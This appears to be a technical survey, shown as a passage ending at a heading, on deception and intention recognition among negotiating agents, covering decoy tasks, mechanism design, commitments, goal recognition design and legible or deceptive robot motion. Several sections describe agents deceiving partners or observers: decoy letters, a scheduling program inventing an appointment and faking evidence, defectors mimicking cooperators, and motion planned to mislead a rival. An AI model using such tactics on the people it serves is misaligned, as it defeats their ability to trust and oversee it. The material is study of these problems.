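Delivery costs on a map with loops are subadditive but needn't be concave, and a decoy can then benefit the agent who declares it, even under an all-or-nothing deal. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, the office and six addresses lie on a ring road, 1 unit apart. A seventh address, $h$, lies in the middle of a 2-unit short cut from the office to the third address along the ring. Ben has letters for the first two addresses, a round trip of 4 units. Ada has letters for the other four on the ring and returns by the short cut, a trip of 6 units. One person could deliver all the letters by walking round the ring, a trip of 7 units.

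If both are honest, they save $6 + 4 - 7 = 3$ units, and the odds of the lottery give each an expected gain of 1.5. If Ada does all the work with probability $p$, her expected gain is $6 - 7p = 1.5$, so $p$ is 9/14.

Ada now declares an extra letter for $h$. She passes $h$ on her own way home, so her declared cost is still 6. But someone who walks the whole ring doesn't pass $h$ and must travel 2 more units to reach it. The joint cost therefore appears to be 9 and the saving only 1, which they split equally. Setting Ada's gain, $6 - 9p$, to 0.5 gives a new probability of $p = 11/18$.

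| | Ada is honest | Ada declares the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent cost of Ada's letters | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of Ben's letters | 4 | 4 |
| Apparent cost of all the letters | 7 | 9 |
| Chance that Ada delivers everything | 9/14 | 11/18 |
| Ada's actual gain | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| Ben's actual gain | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When the lottery picks Ada, she skips $h$ and walks 7 units, so her expected gain is $6 - 7 \times \frac{11}{18} \approx 1.72$. When it picks Ben, she writes a junk letter and he delivers it. Ada gains 0.22 from the lie and Ben loses 1. The other 0.78 of his loss is wasted, because with probability $\frac{7}{18}$ he walks 2 extra units to deliver the junk letter.

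A penalty would stop this lie if the extra letter were a phantom. Ben would ask for the letter with probability $\frac{7}{18}$, so any fine above $0.22 \div \frac{7}{18} \approx 0.57$ units would, on average, outweigh Ada's gain from lying. A penalty doesn't work against a decoy, because Ada always has a letter to hand over.

Ada also needs to know very little about Ben. Let $a$ be the cost of her letters, $b$ the cost of his and $j$ the joint cost. The chance that she has to deliver everything is

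$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2j}$$

If her round is longer than his, $a - b$ is positive, and a larger $j$ makes $p$ smaller. She only has to choose a decoy on her own route, so that $a$ stays the same. Depending on Ben's letters, the decoy then raises the apparent joint cost, which helps her, or leaves it unchanged, which does no harm. She doesn't need to know where his letters are going. She only needs to know that his round is shorter, which she could learn by watching him for a few weeks. If his round were longer, the same decoy could make her more likely to do all the work.

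### Rules that make honesty the best policy

The table applies mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a good outcome. The field's central term, "incentive compatible", describes rules under which each participant does best by reporting truthfully when the others do.

In an example from Rosenschein's lecture, a telephone collects bids from three companies to carry a call, and the lowest prices they could accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the cheapest company has a reason to guess at its rivals' prices and bid higher than 18. If it guesses wrong and bids 21, it loses a call it could have carried most cheaply. But if the winner receives the second-lowest bid, a company's bid affects only whether it wins. For the cheapest company, asking for more than 18 cents could lose it a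 profitable call, and asking for less could win it an unprofitable one. All three companies can therefore bid honestly, and the customer pays 20 cents instead of 18.

According to the revelation principle, for any set of rules that leads to some outcome in equilibrium, an incentive-compatible set leads to the same outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version of the principle to Gibbard in 1973 and the most general version to Roger Myerson.

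The proof uses a trusted mediator that does any lying on the agents' behalf. Suppose that, under the original rules, an agent of type $\theta$ does best by sending the message $s(\theta)$, which may be false. Under the new rules, each agent privately tells the mediator its type, and the mediator computes $s(\theta)$ and applies the original rules to it. If an agent could gain by reporting $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$, it could also have gained under the original rules by sending $s(\theta')$ instead of $s(\theta)$. Since $s(\theta)$ was its best message, it has no reason to lie to the mediator.

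An example in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) shows that this honesty can cost a negotiator money. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller, and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each party knows only its own value. Trade is worthwhile unless the object is worth $80 to the seller and $20 to the buyer. A mediator asks each party for its value and, if the reported values make trade worthwhile, sets the price halfway between them.

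If the object is worth $0 to the seller and the buyer is honest, an honest seller gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. A seller who claims the object is worth $80 gets $90 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $45, so the seller lies. The buyer's best reply is to be honest, since a buyer who values the object at $100 gains $10 by paying $90 and would get no deal by claiming $20.

The mediator could remove the seller's reason to lie by changing the rules to "trade at $90 whenever the buyer reports $100", because the seller's report would no longer affect the outcome. But the results would be the same as before, including the failure to trade when the object is worth $0 to the seller and $20 to the buyer.

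Myerson finds a better truthful plan. If both parties are eager to trade, they trade at $50. If only one is, they trade with probability 5/6, at $20 if the seller is the eager one and at $80 if the buyer is. An eager party then expects $33.33 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it gains nothing by lying.

| Rules | Share of worthwhile trades made | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Split the difference, if both were honest | All | $35.00 |
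| Split the difference, with the seller lying | Two in three | $30.00 |
| Myerson's truthful plan | Eight in nine | $33.33 |

The one-in-six chance of no deal deters lying. The mediator has to let some trades fail even though it knows they are good and everyone tells the truth.

Myerson points out that a plan like this works only if the two parties report separately. A seller who already knew that the buyer was eager would get $50 by honestly reporting $0, but could expect $66.67 by claiming $80. Recognition can therefore undermine the plan, because a seller who can infer the buyer's value from behavior, such as repeated visits to look at the object, has a reason to lie.

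### What no trading rule can achieve

One might hope that cleverer rules would save every good trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is generally impossible. They consider one seller and one buyer whose values are private, independent and drawn from continuous ranges that overlap. No set of rules can then satisfy all of these conditions:

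- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

By the revelation principle, rules that don't ask for honest reports can't do it either.

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) gives the size of the loss when the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible rules, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. They make about 56% of the worthwhile trades but get about 84% of the possible gain, because the trades they miss are the least valuable ones.

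The theorem has limits. Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, show that the loss under the best rules shrinks as more traders join the market. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, argue that the theorem depends on an assumption about how people value money. If traders dislike risk enough, or if what they would pay depends strongly on their wealth, two of them can trade efficiently despite their private information. So the theorem is most relevant to traders who care only about their average profit, as companies' bargaining programs might.

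Watching the other party helps less here than with letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give the example of two cars approaching an intersection. Their lanes show where each one is going, but not how much either driver cares about getting through first. They write that goal recognition can discover the drivers' intentions, but that the value a driver puts on a goal is harder to infer from short-term evidence. A driver in a hurry may drive the same way as one who is merely impatient.

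Zlotkin and Rosenschein also study bargaining in which one agent's actions can help or obstruct the other, as when two agents want the same blocks in different arrangements. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991), they found that agents can benefit from lying there too. Rosenschein adds in his lecture that lies are harder to prevent in this kind of bargaining than in task sharing.

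### What watching adds

Ada's phantom letter was safe because Ben couldn't see what she did after the deal. If he could follow her, he would see her turn back at the near street without visiting the address beyond it. She could avoid this only by walking the whole way, which would take 8 units when her own round takes 6. Recognition can therefore expose a lie that bargaining alone would not, which makes a penalty possible. It can also reveal hidden tasks. In the loop example, Ada was supposed to have a free morning, but Ben would see her walking to an address on her usual round. This evidence is weaker, since she might have another reason to go there.

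If Ada carries out a decoy task by going to $h$ and putting a junk letter through the door, Ben sees the same thing he would see if the letter were real, so he learns nothing about whether she lied.

But watching can still make the lie unprofitable. Ada gained 1.72 because she skipped her own decoy whenever she did the round. If she has to go to $h$ to avoid being caught, her gain falls to 0.5, a third of what honesty would have given her. The same reasoning applies to every decoy under an all-or-nothing deal. Let $a^*$ and $j^*$ be the apparent costs of her letters and of all the letters once she has added the decoy. If she carries out everything she declared, her gain is

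$$\frac{a + b - j}{2} - \frac{a^* - a}{2} - \frac{j^* - j}{2}$$

The first term is her gain from honesty. Extra tasks never lower a cost, so the other two terms can only reduce it.

Ben can deter Ada without seeing everything she does. Ada does the round eleven times in eighteen, so if he always noticed that she had skipped $h$, a fine above about 0.36 units would be enough. If he noticed half the time, the fine would have to be above 0.73. He does need some way to collect the fine after the work is done.

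This protection depends on the decoy taking a lot of effort to carry out, compared with what the agent gains by being believed. When agents arrange meetings, a decoy may take almost no effort. Rosenschein mentions a scheduling program that invents an appointment to get a meeting moved to the time its owner prefers. The owner could back up the lie by booking a haircut for the time of the invented appointment, and a colleague who checked would see the owner keeping it.

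## Recognising a partner's intention or asking for a commitment

A fine would deter Ada from declaring a decoy, but only if Ben could collect it. Where nobody enforces promises, an agent can try to predict which partners will cooperate, and cooperate only with them. Most research on whether this works uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can give up $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1.

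In these evolutionary models, players with different strategies meet in pairs. Players sometimes copy another player's strategy, and are more likely to do so if that player has been earning more. Occasionally a player switches strategy at random. A strategy does well if the population spends much of its time with everyone using it.

### Judging a partner by past moves

Han, Pereira and Santos (2011), in *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, consider players who meet repeatedly. A recogniser remembers its last $M$ rounds with each partner and uses them to judge whether that partner generally intends to cooperate with it. Let $k$ be the number of those rounds in which the recogniser cooperated minus the number in which it defected, and let $n$ be the same balance for the partner. For a partner who intends to cooperate, the model sets

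$$\text{prior} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s k}{2M}, \qquad \text{likelihood of the partner's record} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{n}{2M}$$

For a partner who intends to defect, the plus signs become minus signs. The prior depends on the recogniser's own record because a partner it has treated well has more reason to trust it. The constant $s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much this matters. Bayes' rule then reduces to a simple test. The recogniser cooperates if

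$$s k + n \ge 0$$

Suppose the memory is five rounds and $s$ is 0.5. Two recognisers have always cooperated, and then one defects by mistake. The other now has $k = 5$ and $n = 3$, so it keeps cooperating, and so does the one that made the mistake. Two players using tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, would take turns defecting after the same mistake. Two using "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that went well and changes one that didn't, would recover after one round of mutual defection. But "win-stay, lose-shift" cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects. A recogniser cooperates with such a partner only once, because after the first round its total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

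Han and colleagues tested recognisers against these two strategies, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The population spent more time made up entirely of recognisers than entirely of players using any one rival strategy, even when players sometimes made mistakes.

The likelihoods in this model are assumptions, which the same researchers replaced with learned ones in *The Role of Intention Recognition in The Evolution of Cooperative Behavior* (2011). They recorded how often each of the four rival strategies made each move in each situation, with 5% of moves going wrong. The recogniser multiplied these frequencies to find the most probable strategy. In test games of five to ten rounds, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified 99.9% of unconditional defectors but only 58% of players using win-stay, lose-shift.

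This recogniser then makes whichever move has earned more against the strategy it has identified, so it exploits unconditional cooperators. This exploitation stabilises cooperation. In a population playing tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators earn as much as everyone else and can become common by chance, and defectors then exploit them. Recognisers earn more than unconditional cooperators and so keep them rare.

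Two recognisers cooperate in every round except the third, when both defect because they briefly mistake each other for unconditional cooperators. With the payoffs above, each gets $3(m-1)$ over $m$ rounds, whereas a defector playing a recogniser gets 4 in the first round and nothing after that. Three rounds are therefore enough for a recogniser to get more from another recogniser than a defector would.

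### Predict first, and ask if unsure

Players who meet only once have no record to consult. They can look for other signs of what a partner will do, or they can ask for a commitment. Han, Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, study a strategy that does both:

1. The player predicts whether its partner will cooperate, with a confidence between 0 and 1.
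2. If the confidence is above a threshold $\theta$, the player acts on the prediction. It cooperates with an expected cooperator and defects against an expected defector.
3. Otherwise, it pays a cost $\epsilon$ to offer a commitment. If the partner accepts, the player cooperates, and a partner who then defects must pay it compensation $\delta$. If the partner refuses, they don't play and both get nothing.

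A prediction's probability of being correct is $r$ times the player's confidence in it. Han and colleagues assume that every level of confidence is equally common, so a player with a threshold of 0.28 offers a commitment in 28% of its meetings. If $r$ is 1, its predictions in the other 72% are right 64% of the time.

Besides unconditional cooperators and defectors, the population includes proposers, who offer a commitment every time, and two kinds of player who take advantage of commitments. Fake committers accept the offer and defect anyway. Free-riders defect unless someone offers them a commitment, which they accept and honour, but they never give up any payoff to arrange one.

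The table gives average payoffs under the model's formulas, with $\epsilon = 2$, $\delta = 4$ and $r = 1$. It compares what the members of a population get from each other with what a single newcomer of another kind gets from them.

| Population | Members | Lone defector | Lone fake committer | Lone free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts on its prediction ($\theta = 0$) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
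| Combines the two ($\theta = 0.28$) | 1.94 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.88 |
| Always offers a commitment ($\theta = 1$) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

Prediction alone is right only half the time here, so it lets in every kind of defector. Commitment alone stops defectors and fake committers, but free-riders still get the full benefit of cooperation without giving up any payoff to arrange the commitment. Only the combination leaves defectors, fake committers and free-riders all worse off than the players who use it. It beats free-riders because it often plays them without a commitment, when they would defect, and defects as well.

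Proposers can survive alongside free-riders, because free-riders get nothing from each other. In a population of only these two types, both earn the same when the share of proposers is $(3-\epsilon)/(3-\epsilon/2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the cost of arranging a commitment. That share is 97% if the cost is 0.2, half if it is 2, and zero if it is 3. Proposers can also insist on sharing the cost. Han, Pereira and colleagues found this especially effective in *Emergence of Cooperation via Intention Recognition, Commitment, and Apology*.

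A partner's acceptance is weak evidence of its intentions, because honest partners, free-riders and fake committers all accept. The commitment changes how free-riders behave, and a large enough penalty also changes how fake committers behave.

According to *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, players who propose commitments in a one-shot dilemma can't isolate defectors without an alliance with free-riders who accept commitments, unless the proposers can tell beforehand who will accept.

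### Where the combination is better

With the payoffs in the table, a lone free-rider earns less than the members if the threshold is between about 0.23 and 0.63. To spread in a population of free-riders, the combined strategy also needs a threshold of at least 0.27. Below that, it loses more by relying on poor predictions than it gains from commitments.

The range of thresholds that keep free-riders out narrows as the cost of commitment rises, and above a cost of about 2.7 no threshold works. In simulations with a cost of 3, Han and colleagues found that the population spent 48% of its time as free-riders, 17% using the combined strategy and 2% as proposers.

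Prediction also reduces the compensation needed to deter fake committers. A fake committer gets $4 - \delta$ against a proposer, so the compensation $\delta$ must be above 2 to leave it worse off than the proposer. Against the combined strategy with a threshold of 0.28, compensation above about 0.8 is enough, because the player often predicts the defection and doesn't offer a commitment.

Across many settings, Han and colleagues found that adding prediction increased cooperation most when commitments were expensive to arrange or the compensation was low. The best threshold fell as predictions became more accurate or commitments more expensive, but it hardly depended on the compensation. Players did well by relying on prediction alone if its accuracy was always at least 90%, or at least 60% when commitments were weak.

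Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't make the combined strategy permanent. An unconditional cooperator gets 1.96 against players using the strategy, slightly more than the 1.94 they get against each other, because it never defects by mistake or gives up payoff to arrange a commitment. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread, and defectors can then exploit them.

### Caring about partners who care back

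Predicting a move is harder when the game keeps changing. A player who has seen a partner share food may have to guess whether the same partner will lend money. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, address this by having players infer how much others value their welfare. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" maximises

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j\, B_{ij}$$

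where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is player $j$'s payoff, and $B_{ij}$ is the probability it gives to $j$ being a reciprocator too. If giving costs 1 and brings the other player 3, it gives when $B_{ij}$ is above one third. Reciprocators start at 0.5, so they cooperate with strangers in this game.

Suppose Alice may be a reciprocator, a selfish player or an altruist who values everyone's payoff equally, with priors of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Players make the wrong move one time in 40. Bob is a reciprocator, and Alice has just had the chance to give him something:

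| What Alice did | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, on the first move | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Kept, after Bob had kept | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Gave, after Bob had kept | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

Alice keeps in both of the first two rows, but Bob reaches opposite conclusions. After Bob has kept, a reciprocator would think he is selfish and keep too. To see this, Bob has to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this infinite regress by assuming that both players know what they have both seen. Bob can then work out Alice's beliefs the way an outsider who had seen the same events would.

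They tested the reciprocators in populations of ten, in games with randomly chosen options, costs and benefits. When each pair played three or more games, reciprocators became the most common type. With nine games per pair, they stayed ahead of selfish players until almost 30% of moves were mistakes. Reciprocators also succeeded when no pair met twice, as long as other players saw enough of what happened.

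Mistakes in observation did more damage than mistakes in action. When players misperceived 7.5% of moves, selfish players won, because observers formed different beliefs but assumed that everyone had seen the same thing.

In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, reciprocators also beat tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and several other fixed strategies in nearly all the conditions tested. The fixed strategies broke down once more than 10% of moves were mistakes, while reciprocators coped with two to three times as many. Reciprocators could treat a single defection by a trusted partner as a probable mistake.

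An agent's concern for its partner matters as much as its ability to infer the partner's intentions. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents that learned about their partners cooperated only slightly more than agents that did not. Agents with enough empathy, meaning weight given to the partner's payoff, cooperated almost all the time with or without this learning. A selfish agent can use accurate predictions to decide whom to exploit as well as whom to trust.

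### Helping without being asked

An assistant whose only aim is to help needs to know what its partner is trying to do, but it doesn't need to decide whether the partner deserves help. It also has to decide when to act. As *MindZero* (2026) points out, an assistant that waits too long can't help much, while one that guesses too early may have to undo its work.

Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this in a grid of locked rooms in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*. An actor must fetch the right keys to reach its goal, and a helper that doesn't know the goal can fetch keys and open doors. In one example, the actor needs 17 steps alone but only 11 if the helper opens a particular door.

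The helper infers a probability for each goal from how closely the actor follows an efficient plan for it. It then chooses the task $a$ that saves the most steps on average:

$$\text{expected saving}(a) = \sum_g P(g \mid O)\,\big[\text{cost of } g \text{ now} - \text{cost of } g \text{ after } a\big]$$

The helper's best task may serve the less likely goal. Suppose the red goal has a probability of 0.6 and the green goal 0.4. Opening one door saves 6 steps, but only if the goal is red, so the expected saving is 3.6 steps. Opening another saves 10 steps, but only if the goal is green, so the expected saving is 4 steps. The helper therefore opens the second door first.

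Shen and colleagues compared five helpers on 500 problems with two to six candidate goals. An actor without help needed 40 steps on average.

| Helper | Average steps saved | Problems in which it saved steps |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 | not given |
| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 10.1 | 45% |
| Settles on a goal after six actions | 9.9 | 58% |
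| Settles once a goal is slightly ahead | 12.0 | 62% |
| Keeps updating its probabilities | 13.7 | 65% |

Most of the benefit came from choosing tasks sensibly, since a helper that never tried to recognise the goal still saved 10.1 steps. Recognising the goal saved another 3.6 steps if the helper remained open to other goals, but none if it settled on one after six actions.

Settling on a goal early slowed the actor down even more when its moves were unpredictable. When 30% of them were random, the actor needed 91 steps alone, 58 with the helper that kept updating, 60 with the one that ignored the evidence, and about 70 with either of the helpers that settled on a goal. At 40% random moves, however, the helper that settled once a goal was slightly ahead did marginally better than the one that kept updating.

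The actor in these tests had no reason to mislead its helper, and the helper would have no defence against an actor that walked towards the wrong goal on purpose.

### How accurate the predictions have to be

A serious objection to the model of commitments is that it assumes the accuracy of recognition instead of deriving it from anything a player could see, and the results are sensitive to that accuracy. With the payoffs in the earlier table and a threshold of 0.28, predictions are right 64% of the time, and free-riders stay out only if this figure is above about 63%. If $r$ falls from 1 to below about 0.95, no threshold keeps them out.

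Some evidence suggests that people can recognise a partner's intention well. Han and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, in which people who had met only briefly identified would-be defectors at more than twice the rate expected by chance. But the chance rate depends on how many people defect, so the result doesn't translate directly into a value of $r$.

The other models do get their accuracy from observing behaviour, but they were tested under favourable conditions. The recogniser that was right 82% of the time faced only the four strategies it had learned from, and the Bayesian Reciprocator's prior covers every type of player in its tournament. Neither result covers a partner whose true type is missing from the model's list, in which case the posterior can put high probability on a wrong type.

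### Defectors who learn to look cooperative

The model of commitments also holds accuracy fixed, even though defectors would gain by hiding their intentions. Suppose they learn to look like cooperators, so that a player with a threshold of 0.28 expects cooperation from them 64% of the time instead of 36%. A free-rider's payoff then rises from 1.88 to 2.68, above the members' 1.94. No threshold keeps out free-riders who look exactly like cooperators.

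Unconditional defectors and fake committers would get only 1.84, still less than the members. Commitments limit their payoff because refusing one ends the game and a player who breaks one loses 4 in compensation, however trustworthy they looked. Han, Pereira and Santos, who use an earlier version of the model in *Intention Recognition, Commitment and the Evolution of Cooperation*, accordingly advise relying more on commitments when agents have strong incentives to hide their intentions. But someone has to collect the compensation, so commitments are hardest to use where people need an alternative to enforcement.

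Repeated play offers more protection, because a player can look cooperative only by cooperating some of the time. How often it must cooperate depends on the recogniser's rule. With a memory of five rounds and $s = 0.5$, the recogniser in the first model keeps cooperating with a partner who repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects three times. Its own balance is 5 and the partner's is −1, for a total of 1.5. Every five rounds, the partner gets 18 and the recogniser gets 3, whereas each would get 15 if both always cooperated. None of the four rival strategies tested exploited the rule this way.

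Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a reciprocator's behaviour is a signal that others can't fake without becoming reciprocators themselves. This is true of the selfish players in their simulations, who consider only the payoff from the current game and so reveal themselves quickly. But a selfish player who planned ahead could act as a reciprocator for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. If the stakes are the same in every round, the partner loses little, getting 26 of a possible 30. If the stakes in the tenth round are twenty times as high, the partner loses 20 in that round and ends with 7 instead of the 87 that honest cooperation would have brought.

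## Making goals easier to recognise and false ones costlier

A selfish player can pass for a reciprocator through nine low-stakes rounds because both types have reason to act alike in them. An observer learns more when agents with different goals have to act differently early on. The observer can sometimes arrange this by changing the agent's environment or testing the agent. An honest agent can also help by acting in a way that makes its goal obvious or by offering proof.

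### Changing the environment

On the open grid with goals at (10,4) and (4,10), an efficient agent can take eight steps before it has to reveal which goal it is pursuing. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) proposed judging environments by this number, called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the length of the longest sequence of steps that could begin an optimal plan for either of two goals. Goal recognition design means changing the environment to make that number as small as possible.

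Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, where passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn left or right. One barrier in front of the entrance cuts the number of such steps from four to zero. Keren and colleagues allow only changes that don't lengthen the shortest route to any goal. Among the changes that reduce the number of such steps the most, they choose the one that blocks the fewest actions.

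The number for two goals comes from imagining two agents that leave the start together, each bound for a different goal. A planner finds the most efficient pair of plans, with a tiny bonus for every step the agents take together. The bonus is too small to justify a detour, so the agents stay together for as long as efficient routes allow. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result.

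On the grid, walls that leave only a corridor along the bottom edge to (10,4) and another along the left edge to (4,10) cut the number from 8 to 0, and both trips still take 14 steps. Eight short barriers would have the same effect. Four stop the agent from stepping up off the bottom edge at (1,0) through (4,0), and four stop it from stepping right off the left edge at (0,1) through (0,4). An agent whose first step is to the right can then no longer reach (4,10) in 14 steps, and one whose first step is up can no longer reach (10,4) in 14.

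The two designs differ a great deal if the agent is willing to waste steps:

| Layout | Longest hidden run, no wasted steps | Longest hidden run, up to two wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 8 | 10 |
| Eight short barriers | 0 | 10 |
| One corridor to each goal | 0 | 2 |

With the short barriers, the agent can walk to the right as far as (5,0) and then up to (5,5), where it is six steps from both goals. In the corridors, an agent that starts the wrong way has to walk back, so it can hide its goal only for as many steps as it wastes.

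*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) handles imperfect planners by setting a limit on waste and counting every plan within that limit. If airport passengers may waste a few steps, the number rises from 4 to 6 and the single barrier no longer helps, but three barriers reduce it to 0.

The guarantee covers liars as well as poor planners, since it counts every plan within the limit, whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. It doesn't cover an agent willing to exceed the limit to hide its goal, so the designer needs some idea of what an agent would gain by hiding it. Keren and colleagues mostly set this problem aside by assuming that being watched doesn't change what the agent does. They cite a 2017 paper by Ang and colleagues that treats redesign as a game against attackers who try to hide their targets.

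How much redesign helps depends on the task. In the 2014 tests, the designer could only remove actions, and the better of two search methods found an improvement in 47% of problems in one grid domain, 21% in another and 9% in Blocks World. In the 2019 tests, the designer could also require some actions to come before others, or add sensors where the observer couldn't see everything. The last two columns below are for agents that waste no steps and a designer who can make up to four changes.

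| Domain | Average hidden run, no wasted steps | Average hidden run, up to three wasted steps | Problems improved by restricting actions | Problems improved by sensors, when some actions were hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 12.1 | 82% | 84% |
| Blocks World | 7.0 | 10.1 | 61% | 76% |
| Campus | 1.2 | 5.3 | 50% | 79% |
| Computer intrusion | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0% | 71% |

The improvements were often small. In grid navigation, restricting actions shortened the hidden run by only 1.3 steps on average. In the intrusion domain, plans for different attacks already diverge after about one step, so blocking actions did not shorten the hidden run. The difficulty there came from actions the observer could not see, which raised the average run from 1.1 to 3.5 steps.

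A fixed limit on waste only crudely describes how people plan badly. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) instead models the particular agent, such as one whose patience changes over time, and counts the steps that would be the same whichever goal the agent had.

Redesigning an environment to make goals easier to recognise does not require the agent's cooperation, but whoever controls the environment must want goals to be visible. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) lists goal privacy among the aims that redesign can serve, so a building's owner could use similar methods to keep visitors' destinations secret.

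### Acting so that others understand

An agent that wants to be understood can often make its goal clear through how it moves, without walls to restrict its path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish two properties of movement that people often confuse. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

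They score legibility by the probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$ over the course of the movement:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to time } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$, for example the time remaining, is larger for earlier moments. The probability is calculated from the cost of reaching each goal, using the same exponential that recognisers use.

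On the open grid, an agent heading for (10,4) can go right along the bottom edge and then up, or up to (0,4) and then right. With $\beta = 1$, equal priors and each step weighted by the number of steps still to go, the first route has a legibility score of 0.73 and the second 0.58. Both take 14 steps, so here the agent can be more legible without taking a longer route.

Making a robot's goal easier to recognise often means giving up some efficiency. When a robot reaches for the right-hand one of two objects standing close together, people expect a straight reach, but for much of the way it could be a reach for either object. A path that bows out to the right makes the goal clear sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa's program produced this exaggeration without being told to, by raising a score for how clearly the path showed the goal. Without a limit, it kept bending the path further, because in the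 model more exaggeration always raised the score. They therefore capped how inefficient the path could be.

In a test of the distinction, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and correctness, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations, and gave the predictable ones 0.8 points more on a seven-point scale. Both effects were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation.

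The predictable movement didn't get higher ratings for HERB. In a follow-up, five people each expected a different movement from HERB, for different reasons. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. This is a problem for legible movement too, because the robot calculates legibility from an assumption about what the observer considers efficient.

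A second study in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) supports the cap. More exaggeration made the goal easier to infer up to a point, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's goal. The 2014 paper adds that they became more likely to think the robot was malfunctioning or pursuing neither goal.

Researchers now also generate legible movement with learned models. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises one such system for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are, which matters because exaggerating a movement is pointless where only one goal is plausible. When movement leaves the goal unclear, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot give way or ask for clarification.

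Legibility depends entirely on the agent's good faith. A dishonest agent can replace $G^*$ with a false goal and use the same formula to plan a convincing deception. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that earlier studies found legible movement can make people trust a robot more and feel more comfortable around it. A deceiver would benefit from that too. The observer's only protection is the extra travel that the imitation requires. On the open grid, an agent bound for (4,10) can copy the first four steps of the legible route to (10,4) without lengthening its trip, but copying the fifth adds two steps.

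### Friends and rivals watching at once

A footballer may want a teammate to see where the ball is going and an opponent to guess wrong. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) shows how to plan for both audiences when the two can see different things.

In their example, a truck delivers two of four packages. Two of the four are at factory A and two are at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer can tell which factory each package comes from, but a rival sees only that the truck has loaded a package. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend still has four pairs to choose between. If it takes both from A, the friend knows which pair it is, while the rival still can't rule out any of the six.

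With $n$ candidate goals, Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by

$$\frac{\text{goals the rival still considers possible} - \text{goals the friend still considers possible}}{n-1}$$

Taking both packages from A scores $(6-1)/5 = 1$, the maximum, and taking one from each factory scores 0.4. If the goals are equally likely beforehand and the plan leaves at least $k$ of them possible from the rival's view, the rival has at most a $1/k$ chance of identifying the true one.

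In the larger test problems, which had five candidate goals, average scores were between 0.24 and 0.36, so the rival was left with just about one more possible goal than the friend. The program only had to leave the rival with at least three possible goals and the friend with at most three, so it could stop at a plan well short of the best one.

To inform one observer and not the other, the agent must know what each can see, and the two observers must have different information. An observer who hears "this is for your eyes only" must also consider that the agent may be telling a rival the same thing. At least in this model, an observer keeps every goal that fits what it has seen, so the agent can leave the observer in doubt but can't make it rule out the true goal.

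### Testing the agent

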